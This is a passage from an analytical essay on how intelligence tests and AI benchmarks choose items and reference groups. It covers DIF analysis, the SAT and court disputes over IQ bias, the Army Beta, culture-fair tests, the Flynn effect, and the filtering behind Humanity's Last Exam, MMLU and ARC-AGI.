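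Terman's 1916 results had shown the sexes to be roughly equal, which a defender could cite as evidence for treating them as equal in 1937. But this defense makes the results of one test the reason for choosing the items of the next. By the same reasoning, a gap between races on the old test would justify leaving a gap in the new one, whatever had caused it.

Joseph is less convincing when he says that IQ tests can produce any result their makers want. He relies on a passage in which Jensen calls a similar claim about score distributions "roughly true", but Jensen added that some distributions are much easier to obtain than others. Sex differences are easy to balance because each sex does better on some items. Where one group does worse on nearly every kind of item, discarding the items with the largest gaps will narrow the overall gap but not close it, unless the test maker adds quite different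 tasks. Joseph also claims that the early testers equalized the sexes' scores to remove a distraction from the racial and class differences they wanted to demonstrate, but he quotes no tester who gave that reason.

In 1951, Kenneth Eells and his colleagues tried to find out how much of the class gap came from particular items. They analysed more than 650 items from eight IQ tests, looking for those that required knowledge poorer children had less chance to pick up. A question about the instruments in a symphony orchestra, for example, is easier for a child who has been to a concert. They thought the best general explanation for the class differences was unequal familiarity with words, objects and processes. But they found no reasonable explanation for the large class differences on a "rather substantial number" of items, so a test maker could not have found all the unfair questions just by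 reading them.

### Differential item functioning

Most psychometricians reject the idea that a fair test must give every group the same average score. Jensen called this idea the egalitarian fallacy, because it assumes that the groups are equal in what the test measures, which is the question in dispute. Camilli gives the example of a stopwatch, which is not biased if it accurately shows that one group of runners is faster than another. It would be biased if it gave different times to groups that ran equally fast.

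In 1980 Stephen Jay Gould reviewed Jensen's *Bias in Mental Testing* for The New York Review of Books. He was sure Jensen was right that bias in this technical sense was either absent or correctable, but objected that most people use the word in another sense. If poor schooling has held a child back in arithmetic, the child will get a lower score on an accurate arithmetic test, and many people would still call it unfair to treat that score as a measure of innate ability.

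Psychologists look for suspect questions by analysing differential item functioning, or DIF, which means comparing people from different groups who have the same level of ability. Camilli gives the example of immigrant children who do badly on mathematics questions with a lot of text. Such a question has DIF if immigrant and native-born children who are equally good at mathematics have different success rates on it. The immigrant children's lower marks alone don't show that the questions are biased, because these children may know less mathematics. A question without DIF satisfies measurement invariance for those groups.

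No one can observe ability directly, so the analyst often matches people on their total scores. Suppose 70% of the native-born children who scored 30 out of 40 answered question 12 correctly, but only 50% of the immigrant children with that score did. Question 12 was then relatively hard for the immigrants. The analyst repeats the comparison at every score and averages the results.

Comparing groups matched on total score can find a few odd questions in a sound test, but it can't show that the test as a whole is sound, because the total score comes from the same questions being checked. If every question put immigrant children at the same disadvantage, the matched groups would do equally well on all of them and the analyst would find no problem.

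The comparison can be misleading, as it is for the five-point test from the invented example, where half the items favour men and half are neutral. Among men and women with the same total, the men will tend to have got more of their marks from the items that favour men, and the women more from the neutral ones. The neutral items will therefore look biased in favour of women, and a cautious test maker might throw out some of both kinds. Analysts often try to avoid this by removing the flagged items from the total and matching people again, which helps when most of the test is sound.

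For this reason Camilli insists that DIF is not proof of unfairness. An item is unfair if it is relatively harder for one group and the source of that difficulty is unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. Deciding whether the source is unrelated takes judgment. In a 1984 study, Lorrie Shepard, Camilli and a colleague found that African American pupils did worse relative to white pupils on mathematics word problems than on straightforward calculation. Someone then has to decide whether reading a problem is part of mathematics, and how much of the test should be word problems.

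Discarding questions can change how groups compare on a test. *Performance differences with and without differential item functioning* (2025) examined a postgraduate admission test in Saudi Arabia. Men scored significantly higher on the quantitative part until the researchers deleted the items that showed DIF. Women then averaged 3.98 on that part and men 3.96, while women kept their lead on the verbal part. These averages could mean that the deleted items had been unfair to women, or that the shorter test missed something that men were better at.

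### The dispute over the SAT

In 2003 Roy Freedle published an article in the *Harvard Educational Review* about the SAT, a test American universities use to select students. He had worked for the Educational Testing Service, which then developed the test for the College Board. Freedle compared Black and white candidates with the same total scores and found that, in the verbal section, Black candidates tended to do worse than white candidates on easy questions and better on hard ones.

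He thought this was because easy questions use everyday words, whose meanings vary between communities, while hard questions use rare words that people mostly encounter in books and at school. He proposed a supplementary score based only on the hard questions. He calculated that this would reduce the average gap between Black and white candidates by a third and raise some individuals' verbal scores by 200 points or more.

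Neil Dorans, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, replied that Freedle's data were out of date, that his analysis was faulty and that a score based on half a test would be unfair. Scoring only the hard questions could be unfair because the more often candidates have to guess, the more their scores depend on luck. If the weaker candidates in both groups are mostly guessing, their scores will be similar, and the gap between the groups will narrow whether or not the easy questions were biased.

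Maria Veronica Santelices and Mark Wilson repeated the analysis in 2010 with newer data and tried to address the technical criticisms. They again found that verbal questions worked differently for Black and white candidates. Dorans responded that they had misrepresented the issue.

Their replication makes it hard to dismiss Freedle's pattern as a quirk of old data, but it is weaker evidence for his remedy. When two people have the same total, the one who does worse on the easy questions must do better on the hard ones, so we can't tell from the scores which half of the test is at fault. Freedle blamed the easy half because of his theory about words. Someone who thought everyday vocabulary was the fairer test could use the same results to blame the hard half.

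### Two judges

American courts had to decide similar questions with less statistical help. In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), Black families challenged California's use of IQ tests to place children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". Black children made up about 10% of the state's pupils but about 25% of the pupils in these classes. Judge Robert Peckham barred the state from using the tests to place Black children there. He put the burden on California to show that the tests picked out the right Black children for these classes, and found that it had not done so. He also remarked that test makers had changed their items to give boys and girls equal average scores but had never tried to do the same for race, which is the inconsistency Joseph complains of.

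A year later, in *PASE v. Hannon*, Judge John Grady heard a similar challenge to the Chicago schools and reached the opposite conclusion. He went through the Stanford-Binet and the Wechsler children's scales question by question, and printed the questions in his opinion with his view of each. He thought eight of the Wechsler questions and one from the Stanford-Binet were biased or suspect. One of them asks what a child should do if a much smaller child starts a fight. He thought these nine questions, out of several hundred, were too few to matter, particularly because schools did not place children on IQ alone.

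Grady's method is easier to criticise. Camilli cites studies in which experts tried to pick out the items that would show DIF, and their opinions bore little relation to the statistics. If specialists can't do this reliably by reading the questions, a judge probably can't either. For example, the psychologist Frank Miele had reported in 1979 that the question about the fight was easier for Black children than for white children, compared with the rest of the test.

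Peckham's approach avoids this problem because he asked for evidence that the tests served their purpose. But a critic could say that he treated unequal numbers in the classes as suspicious before anyone had shown that the numbers were wrong. Peckham also wanted the state to justify the tests, while Grady wanted the families to show what was wrong with them. Because there was no agreed way to detect bias in a whole test, the outcome depended heavily on which side had to prove its case.

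### Humanity's Last Exam

Makers of AI benchmarks also try out their questions and discard many. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions, most of them at the level of a specialist researcher. They range from translating ancient inscriptions to hummingbird anatomy. Nearly 1,000 contributors, many of them academics, competed for $500,000 in prizes.

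The organisers tested each question on several leading language models of the time before human reviewers saw it. A question that required an exact answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that might be luck. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, some presumably reworked versions of earlier ones, and about 13,000 got past the models. Experts then reviewed these and chose the final set.

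OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which were among the models used in the filter, scored about 3% and 8% on the published test. The filter had largely guaranteed these low scores, so they are a poor measure of how far machines were behind human experts. A model that could answer 80% of the questions experts write and one that could answer only 20% would both score close to zero, because the organisers discard the questions each model gets right. The organisers acknowledged that the low scores were partly a result of this design, and that the models got anything right mainly because their answers vary from one attempt to the next.

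The human side of the comparison is just as selective. Each question came from someone who believed they knew the answer, but no panel of people took the whole exam, and no single person could do well on it. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that separated two groups, which is a more drastic selection than any in the 1937 Stanford-Binet, where Terman and Merrill removed items that did so.

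The filter was reasonable because models were scoring about 90% on older benchmarks, and a test on which every model gets nearly full marks can't distinguish between them. The filter produced a test with plenty of room for improvement. The near-zero scores of earlier models don't matter much for comparing later ones.

If a contributor supplied a wrong answer, a model that gave the right one was marked wrong, which made the question more likely to pass the filter. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official answers. A review by the exam's organisers put the figure at about 18%. At either rate, a model that answered every question correctly could not get full marks.

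Scores have risen fast. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 56.8% in April 2026, or 64.7% when it could use tools such as web search. More capable models have appeared since. The early score of 3% did not measure how much human expertise machines had, so the rise to 57% over 15 months does not measure how much they gained. ARC-AGI's makers also filter tasks by human performance, keeping those that people have solved.

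### Western questions in MMLU

The choice of questions can also affect a score gap without anyone intending it. In 2020, Hendrycks and several colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. They took many of the questions from practice materials for exams, a large share of them American. For several years MMLU was the standard measure of a language model's general knowledge, and developers who wanted to test a model in other languages often just translated it.

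For *Global MMLU*, a paper from December 2024, Shivalika Singh and colleagues asked people to label a sample of 2,850 of the questions they were translating, 50 from each subject. About 28% required knowledge specific to a culture, region or dialect. Among the questions that depended on geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. A model that answers a translated question about American constitutional law in Yoruba shows some command of Yoruba but very little knowledge of Nigeria.

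The researchers then scored models separately on the questions that needed cultural knowledge and those that didn't. The models' rankings changed between the two sets, and shifted more on the cultural questions. A model could therefore rise or fall in the rankings without any change to the model itself, just as men and women changed places in the invented example.

Translation can't fix this, because a perfectly translated question about the US Supreme Court is still about a US institution. In 2025, the Global PIQA project instead had 335 researchers from 65 countries write questions about everyday physical common sense in more than 100 languages and varieties. Over half of the questions mention local foods, customs or other cultural details. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in some languages with little online text, on a test where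 guessing earns 50%.

Singh and colleagues kept the Western questions. They released improved translations of MMLU in 42 languages, with labels on the sampled questions, and recommended that developers report results on the two kinds separately. Separate reporting resembles the alternative that the experts in Buffalo considered in 1913, when they wondered whether boys and girls needed separate standards.

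## Tests meant to be free of language and culture

Since the First World War, other test makers have tried to write tests that need no local knowledge, first by removing words and then by removing pictures of everyday things.

### The Army Alpha and Beta

In 1917, after the United States entered the war, psychologists led by Robert Yerkes and including Terman wrote two intelligence tests that examiners could give to a whole room of recruits at once. One, the Alpha, was for men who could read English. It had arithmetic problems, number series and a section on general information. Recruits had to say whether Crisco was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product, and whether Christy Mathewson was famous as a writer, an artist, a baseball player or a comedian. A man who had learned his English in Dublin could do little better than guess at these questions, which were easy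 for anyone who read American newspapers.

The Beta was for men who could not read English or spoke it poorly, and about 483,000 of them took it. *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) describes its seven parts. Men traced routes through mazes, counted the cubes in drawings, continued rows of Xs and Os, copied symbols from a key, compared long numbers, drew the missing parts of pictures, and worked out how shapes fitted together into a square. Examiners explained each part mostly by mime and simple commands, and could add a few words in Italian, Russian or another language. The men had between 1 minute 45 seconds and 3 minutes for each part. Many camps had no proper rooms for testing, so some men took the Beta in mess halls or storage buildings, and some sat on the floor. One examiner still remembered more than forty years later that men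 who had never held a pencil before had worked very hard.

The Army's picture test removed the words but still required considerable familiarity with American life. Recruits had to notice that a pig was missing its tail, but also that a tennis court was missing its net and a phonograph its horn. Brigham later used the Army's scores to rank nationalities, though the scores made little difference to most men within the Army.

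### Gould's students and Warne's

In *The Mismeasure of Man*, Gould argued that the Beta's instructions must have bewildered or terrified most recruits, that the time limits made the test a frantic rush, and that it was "ludicrous" to think it measured intelligence. He gave it to 53 of his Harvard undergraduates, following the original instructions. Thirty-one earned an A and 16 a B, but six got a C, the Army's average rating. Fewer than half finished the cube-counting, the symbol-copying or the number-checking. If Harvard students ran out of time, a recruit who had never taken a test had little chance of showing his ability.

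Warne and his colleagues went back to the Army's reports and found that Gould had used them selectively. Gould quoted a complaint from a camp in Georgia that men at the back of the room could not hear, and attributed it to the camp's chief tester. It came from one of 14 commanding officers, and the other 13 reports were favourable. The psychologists had tried longer time limits but shortened them because men who could read found the test too easy. Gould also wrote that "vast numbers" of men scored zero on parts of the test. On average, about 5% of men scored zero on each part, but this figure covers only men literate enough to take the Alpha as well, so the share may have been higher among the rest. Of all the men who took the Beta, 4% scored below 10 out of 118.

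The Army's figures also suggest that language was not much of a barrier. Among white recruits with eight years of schooling, the median score of the foreign-born was only 1.9 points below that of the native-born. Among those with four years, the foreign-born did slightly better. But immigrants who had lived in the United States longer scored higher than recent arrivals, as they would if the test rewarded familiarity with American life. Yerkes's report gave another possible explanation, that the more successful immigrants were the ones who had stayed, but did not settle which was correct.

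Warne and colleagues then gave the Beta to 205 psychology students at their own university, which admits almost anyone who applies. They registered their analyses in advance because they knew they admired the test's makers and disliked Gould's book. They expected their students to match or beat Gould's Harvard students, but only 14% earned an A, compared with 58% at Harvard, and 54% got a C. This weakens Gould's case, since a meaningless test would hardly have separated the students of a highly selective university from those of an unselective one. Scores also correlated at 0.38 with the students' self-reported results on a college admission test, but at only 0.14 with their grades. The test's reliability was 0.49, below a common minimum of 0.7.

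Gould objected that three of the seven parts used written numbers, which illiterate men might not know well. If this affected their scores, those three parts should have formed a separate factor. Warne and his colleagues looked for one in two sets of wartime results and found that it would have correlated at 0.975 with the factor for the other four parts. The numbers therefore don't seem to have been a separate obstacle.

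The same method can't rule out an obstacle that affected the whole test. A man who had never held a pencil would have done worse on all seven parts, so the general factor would have reflected his difficulty with pencils as well as his reasoning. Results from American students in the 2010s can't show how he would have coped either. Warne and his colleagues defend the pictures by replying that a recruit from the countryside had probably seen a pig. He was less likely to have seen a tennis match, and they concede that the picture section is an exception to their view that much of the Beta needs little cultural knowledge. Gould was wrong to say that the Beta measured nothing worth calling intelligence, but right that its makers had not made it free of culture.

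### Raven's matrices and Cattell's culture-fair test

The obvious next step was to remove everyday objects, such as pigs and phonographs, from the tests. In 1938 the British psychologist John Raven published the Progressive Matrices, which use only abstract patterns. In a typical item, eight figures fill a three-by-three grid except for the bottom right corner. Suppose the top row has one circle, then two, then three, and the middle row has one, two and three squares. The bottom row has one triangle, two triangles and a gap. The person picks the missing figure, three triangles, from a set of options. Harder items combine several rules or use subtler ones.

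The standard version of Raven's Progressive Matrices has 60 items in five sets, and each set starts with easy items so that people can learn the method as they go. Raven had been testing people in homes, schools and workplaces for a study of mental deficiency, and wanted a test that was simple to give and score. He did not regard the matrices as a complete test of intelligence, and published a vocabulary test to go with them, but other psychologists came to treat them as one of the purest measures of g.

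Raymond Cattell, one of the psychologists behind CHC, published what he called a "culture-free" test in 1940. It also had matrices, along with series to continue and sets of figures in which one did not belong. In another kind of item, the person saw a dot, for example inside a circle but outside a square, and had to find the only drawing of several where a dot could be placed in the same relation to both shapes.

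Cattell later renamed the test "culture-fair", a more modest claim that people from different cultures are about equally familiar or unfamiliar with the material. But a child who has spent years with worksheets already knows that a row of drawings is a sequence read from left to right and that small differences between the drawings matter, while a child who has never been to school has to work this out during the test.

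### The Davis-Eells Games

Allison Davis, an anthropologist at the University of Chicago, and Kenneth Eells had worked together on the 1951 study that looked for items unfair to poorer children. For their own test, they looked for situations familiar to every child, rather than material strange to all of them. Their Davis-Eells Games of 1953 used cartoons of ordinary life and were meant for children in the first six years of school. The teacher read everything aloud in everyday language and presented the test as a set of games. In some items, the children chose the picture that showed the best way of doing something. In others, they heard several explanations of a scene and chose the most likely.

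If unfamiliar words and objects had caused the class gap, the Games should have narrowed it. In 1955 William Coleman and Annie Ward compared children from richer and poorer homes on the Games and on a conventional test, and found that the Games did not significantly reduce the gap. Sidney Rosenblum and two colleagues gave the Games to lower-class children whom schools had classified as retarded, and the children did no better than on ordinary tests. The Games also tended to predict school achievement less well than conventional tests did, and they fell out of use.

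Defenders of IQ tests, including Jensen, saw results like these as evidence against the charge of bias. Test makers had done what the critics wanted, and the gap remained. To them, it therefore seemed to reflect a real difference in reasoning, whatever its cause.

Critics could answer that Davis and Eells had changed the content of the test but not the situation. A teacher still asked questions she already knew the answers to, and children still had to care about getting them right. Middle-class parents ask their children this kind of question at home. Both sides may also have been partly right, if poverty had held back some children's reasoning by the age of six. The test would then have accurately measured an unjust difference, as in Gould's arithmetic example.

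The Games could not show whether the test was still unfair or the social classes differed in ability, because nobody had a separate measure of the children's ability. People could draw either conclusion, depending on whether they already assumed that the classes were equal or that the test was fair. The result does count against the simplest version of the critics' case, in which replacing items about orchestras with items about kitchens would be enough to close the gap.

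### The Flynn effect

Comparisons between generations also made trouble for culture-free testing. Publishers periodically give a new edition of a test to a new reference group and set that group's average at 100, which hides any rise in performance. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, looked at people who had taken both an old and a new edition. They nearly always scored higher on the old one, so the earlier reference group must have performed less well. He calculated that Americans had gained almost 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978. Warne and colleagues put the usual American gain in the twentieth century at three to five points per decade (0.2 to 0.33 standard deviations).

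The gains on Raven's matrices were larger still. The Dutch military gave 40 of Raven's items to nearly all young men, and the share who got more than 24 right rose from 31% in 1952 to 82% in 1981–82. If scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both years, 24 right was about half a standard deviation above the average in 1952 and 0.9 below it thirty years later. The average had therefore risen by 1.4 standard deviations, or about 21 IQ points, which would give the average young man of 1952 an IQ of about 79 by the standards of 1982.

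Genes can't change that much in a generation, so something in people's surroundings must have raised the scores. This alone does not prove that the matrices depend on culture, because those surroundings could have improved people's reasoning itself, just as Dutch conscripts grew taller over the same period. Richard Lynn, a leading hereditarian, attributed much of the rise in scores to better nutrition.

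Better nutrition should improve performance on most tests, but the gains were very uneven. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on Wechsler's Similarities test, which rewards sorting by category, but only about two on his tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. Critics had usually objected most to tests of general knowledge, but scores rose far more on the abstract puzzles that psychologists thought were free of culture.

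Flynn's explanation was that schools and modern jobs had taught people to sort things into categories and reason about abstractions. If asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, an American in 1900 might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. The Kpelle farmers who put the knife with the orange were thinking the same way.

In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues tested whether the scores of different generations were comparable. They found that measurement invariance failed, meaning that people of the same ability but different generations scored differently on some subtests. In the case of the Dutch conscripts, the relation between scores and ability had changed, as well as the men themselves. They warned against applying this finding to gaps between groups tested at the same time, where invariance sometimes holds. The finding casts doubt on the idea that an abstract puzzle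 is equally familiar to everybody.

### Chollet's definition and the core knowledge rule

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark that ARC-AGI-3 continues. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected that most AI benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can buy with enough training data or by building the answers in. He defined intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his formula is:

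intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant knowledge a learner starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond what the learner has seen. If two learners reach the same skill at the same game, but priors and experience add up to 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, the first is four times as intelligent on that game.

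Chollet defines priors and experience by the length of the shortest computer programs that would solve each task. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly, so ARC tries to hold both quantities steady. It limits experience by giving everyone the same few examples, and equalises priors by using puzzles that should need only knowledge all people share. Chollet's definition therefore requires a culture-free test, because people who had practised something similar would look more intelligent than they were.

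The formula also includes the judgment that Anderson finds in the concept of intelligence, because it gives each task a value that Chollet describes as "subjective". Chollet argues that a test of general intelligence has to use human tasks as its frame of reference.

Chollet based the shared knowledge on the theory of core knowledge, which the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others developed from research with infants. It holds that people are born with a basic sense of number and geometry, and that they innately expect objects to hold together and persist, and some objects to act towards goals. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's competition, describes this knowledge as "universally shared by all humans". Chollet had been more careful in 2019, when he wrote that researchers had not settled which knowledge is innate, and that it was unclear whether ARC captured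 it correctly.

An ARC puzzle looks something like an item from Raven's matrices. The player sees about three pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows until it hits a red obstacle and bounces off. The player then gets a new first grid and has to build the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

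Chollet banned language, arrows and pictures of real things from his test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) extends the ban to numerals, recognisable images such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Chollet complains that IQ tests assume a lot of prior knowledge without describing it. He published a list of what his own test assumes, so critics can at least check it.

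### How human testing decided which puzzles to keep

For the first version of ARC, Chollet kept a puzzle if at least one of "three high-IQ humans" had solved it. Two people later scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles used in competitions, and these scores long served as evidence that ARC was easy for people. In 2024, however, researchers at New York University tested 1,729 online workers and found an average score of 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, which are generally easier than the hidden ones.

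Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *ARC-AGI-2* that they had lacked reliable human data. For the second version, they paid 407 people $115 to $150 each for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts.

For ARC-AGI-3, about ten members of the public in San Francisco tried each of the small games. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. It tested 414 candidates, some presumably revised versions of others, and kept 135.

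| Version | People tested | Human results | AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 3, then 2 on hidden puzzles | 97% and 98% for the two | 20% in 2020, 88% in late 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 407 | 75% of attempts, averaged by puzzle | 3% in May 2025, 91% in December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 486 | 42% of attempts on the public games | 0.5% in March 2026, 100% in November 2026 |

The results that ARC Prize published for human players on the 25 public games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. On one game, only two of 14 players succeeded. The foundation describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, which is true in the sense that at least two people completed each game. But a typical person would fail many of the games, and the hidden games are harder than the public ones.

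The AI results for ARC-AGI-3 are on a different scale, because they depend on how many actions a system takes as well as on whether it completes the levels. For each level, the foundation divides the human baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

AI systems have solved, or nearly solved, all three versions of ARC-AGI. *PotARCin* (2026), which tests whether models can reuse the rules they find, describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It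 used the same kind of set-up in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

Some of this progress may resemble the Flynn effect, in that models improved because the puzzles had become familiar. The ARC-AGI-2 files represent each colour by a digit. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it did not name the benchmark or explain the digits, but the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. The foundation concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. It suspects that leading models have practised on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this. It deliberately made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, so GPT-6 Astra's results on them are harder to attribute to practice.

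### Whether the puzzles are equally familiar everywhere

In the foundation's own testing, occupation, programming skill, mathematical background and experience with puzzles had no clear relationship with people's results on ARC-AGI-2. This suggests that the puzzles don't reward any particular professional training. But the factors that Chollet and colleagues name don't include where people grew up or how long they went to school. Everyone in the sample was also willing and able to spend 90 minutes solving puzzles on a computer.

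Testing in San Francisco can't remove the assumptions that people there share. The foundation keeps a game if enough people complete it and otherwise revises it or throws it out, so it will tend to keep games that depend on conventions most Californians know and reject those that depend on conventions known only elsewhere. ARC-AGI-3 has no letters or keys, but it does have levels that get harder, an undo button and, in at least one game, three lives. These are familiar to people who grew up with video games, but someone who has never played one has to find out what they are for, and every action used to find out counts against that person.

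Research on core knowledge gives the claim of universality some support. In 2006 Stanislas Dehaene, Véronique Izard, Pierre Pica and Spelke showed sets of six drawings to the Mundurukú, an Indigenous people in the Brazilian Amazon, many of whom had little or no schooling. Five drawings in each set shared a geometrical property, such as parallel lines, and participants had to point to the one that didn't. They were right about 67% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. This is strong evidence that people don't need school to grasp basic geometry.

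However, the Mundurukú did poorly on the sets that required recognising how one shape had been transformed into another, for example by reflection. The researchers thought such transformations might be harder for everyone, or harder to see in a still picture. ARC puzzles often require this too, since the player has to compare two still grids and work out what changed.

Counting raises a similar difficulty. Chollet's puzzles use quantities up to about ten, but the Mundurukú language has no words for exact numbers above about five. In an earlier study by Pica, Dehaene and others, Mundurukú speakers could compare and add large quantities approximately but had trouble with exact subtraction with numbers above four or five. A puzzle that requires telling seven squares from eight may therefore test something most people learn from their culture, even though it contains no numerals.

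## Choosing the people who set the standard

A raw score means nothing until somebody compares it with other people's scores. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated US bar exam, placing it in about the top 10% of candidates. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that this percentile seemed to come from February sittings in Illinois. Many February candidates failed the previous July, so they do worse than candidates in general. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time. Among people who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and about the 15th on the essays.

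GPT-4's score was 298 in all of these comparisons. Comparing it with lawyers means comparing it with the people who passed, because the people who failed are not lawyers. It is hard to think of a question for which people retaking the exam in February would be the right comparison.

### Terman's reference groups

For the 1916 Stanford-Binet, Terman's team wanted children who were typical of their age. *The Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Scale*, by Terman, Lyman and colleagues, reports that they picked schools that nearly all the local children attended, in communities "of average social status", and tested children within two months of a birthday, whatever grade they were in. Choosing by age made sense because a sample of second-graders would have missed the seven-year-olds whom schools had held back or moved up. The team tested about 1,000 children, 905 of them between 5 and 14.

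The team then fitted the scale to the children. If the median mental age for an age group was too high or too low, they moved tasks to a different year or changed the scoring. After three rounds of this, the median IQ was close to 100 at every age from 4 to 14. An IQ of 100 therefore meant doing as well as the middle child in these schools.

Terman and colleagues removed the results of foreign-born children before setting the standard for their 1916 test. According to Kamin, who testified in *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), the California case about special classes, everyone in the 1916 sample was white and Californian. An immigrant child who later took the test was therefore compared with a group that deliberately excluded immigrants. The score could show how far the child was behind that group, but not how much of the gap was due to being new to English.

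The adult sample was much odder, with about 400 people, including 150 unemployed migrants, 150 delinquents, 40 high school students and 30 businessmen. Terman relied largely on their results to set the "average adult" at a mental age of 16. When the Army's psychologists converted their wartime scores into mental ages, the average white recruit came out at about 13, and some writers concluded that the typical American had the mind of a child. The journalist Walter Lippmann replied in 1922 that this was as silly as saying that the average mile was three-quarters of a mile long. Lippmann was right, because the Army had tested more than 1.7 million men, who were a far better guide to the average adult than Terman's 400. The obvious inference was that Terman had put the adult level too high.

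Psychologists also disagreed about whether all children should have the same reference group. Yerkes and the German psychologist Ernst Meumann thought it fair to judge a child's intelligence only against the average of the child's own social class. In about half of Terman's schools, teachers had sorted the pupils by social status. The median IQ was 93 in the "inferior" group and 107 in the "superior" one, so a child in the "inferior" group with an IQ of 93 would have been below average on Terman's standard but average on Yerkes's.

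Terman and colleagues refused to use separate standards for different social classes. They wrote that it would be just as logical to call it unfair to compare a dull child with normal children. They believed that most of the class difference was innate, partly because the correlation between IQ and social status was 0.43 among the younger children and only 0.29 among the older ones. They reasoned that if homes were responsible, the correlation should have grown as the children spent more years in them. But it could also have fallen because school gave poorer children some of what their homes had not. Their choice of reference group depended partly on a doubtful theory about why the classes differed. A better argument for a single standard is that a poor child who needed extra teaching might have looked average for their social class and gone without it.

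For the 1937 revision, Terman and Merrill's investigators tried out the questions on about 3,000 children around the country, all of them white according to Kamin. Time's *Education* (1937) reported that they ruled out schools in tenement districts and expensive suburban academies. They also dropped a group of preschool children in Colorado who had scored too high. They may have had a good reason, since testers can't find a cross-section of three-year-olds by going to a school, and parents who volunteer their children are often better off. But if they dropped the group because of its scores, they were using a prior idea of the average to decide who could help establish it.

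### Matching the census

The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), published in 1949, had a more carefully balanced reference group. It consisted of 100 boys and 100 girls at each of 11 ages, and the publisher matched their parents' occupations to the 1940 census. All 2,200 children were white, but their averages became the standard for all American children.

Wechsler wrote in a 1944 book that his existing norms "cannot be used for the colored population of the United States", because he had standardized his test on white people only. He thought that norms from a mixed sample could also be interpreted only with special reservations. Schools used his children's scale on Black children anyway, including to place them in special classes in California.

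In the early 1970s, test publishers began to include non-white children in proportion to their share of the population. The revised Wechsler scale of 1974, the WISC-R, again had a sample of 2,200 children, but this time about 15% were non-white, in line with the 1970 census. The Stanford-Binet's publisher gathered a new sample in 1972 from seven districts, including Houston, Denver and Salt Lake City. The sample presumably included Black children in proportion to their numbers there, but the testers did not record anyone's race, so nobody could compare how Black and white children did on particular items.

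Even a sample that matches the census by race can leave people out. *Black Americans Reduce the Racial IQ Gap*, by William Dickens and James Flynn, praises the later Wechsler and Stanford-Binet samples as meticulous. But it notes that the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet included children in special education and children with limited English, while the fourth had not. Black children were more likely than white children to be in these categories, so their average was lower than it would have been under the old rules. Anyone who compared the two editions would have underestimated how much Black children's scores had improved.

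A hypothetical example shows roughly how much the all-white 1949 sample could have affected scores. Suppose white children average 100 on a test with an all-white reference group, Black children average 85, and the standard deviation is 15 in both groups. The publisher then adopts a reference group that is 15% Black. Its average is 97.75 on the old scale, and its standard deviation is about 15.9 because it combines two groups with different averages. When the publisher resets these to 100 and 15, the white average becomes 102 and the Black average 88. Witnesses in *Larry P. v. Riles* gave almost the same averages for the WISC-R, 103 and 88 for children between six and a half and ten and a half.

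The new norms hardly change the gap between the groups, since they move everyone's scores in the same direction. But schools often place children by a cut-off score. If the cut-off is 70, the share of Black children below it falls from 16% to 10%, so on these assumptions more than a third of the Black children below it were there because of the choice of reference group. The share of white children below it falls from 2.3% to 1.1%, so Black children go from being seven times as likely as white children to fall below it to nearly nine times as likely. Including Black children in the reference group would have spared many of them a label but made the disparity that the families complained of slightly worse.

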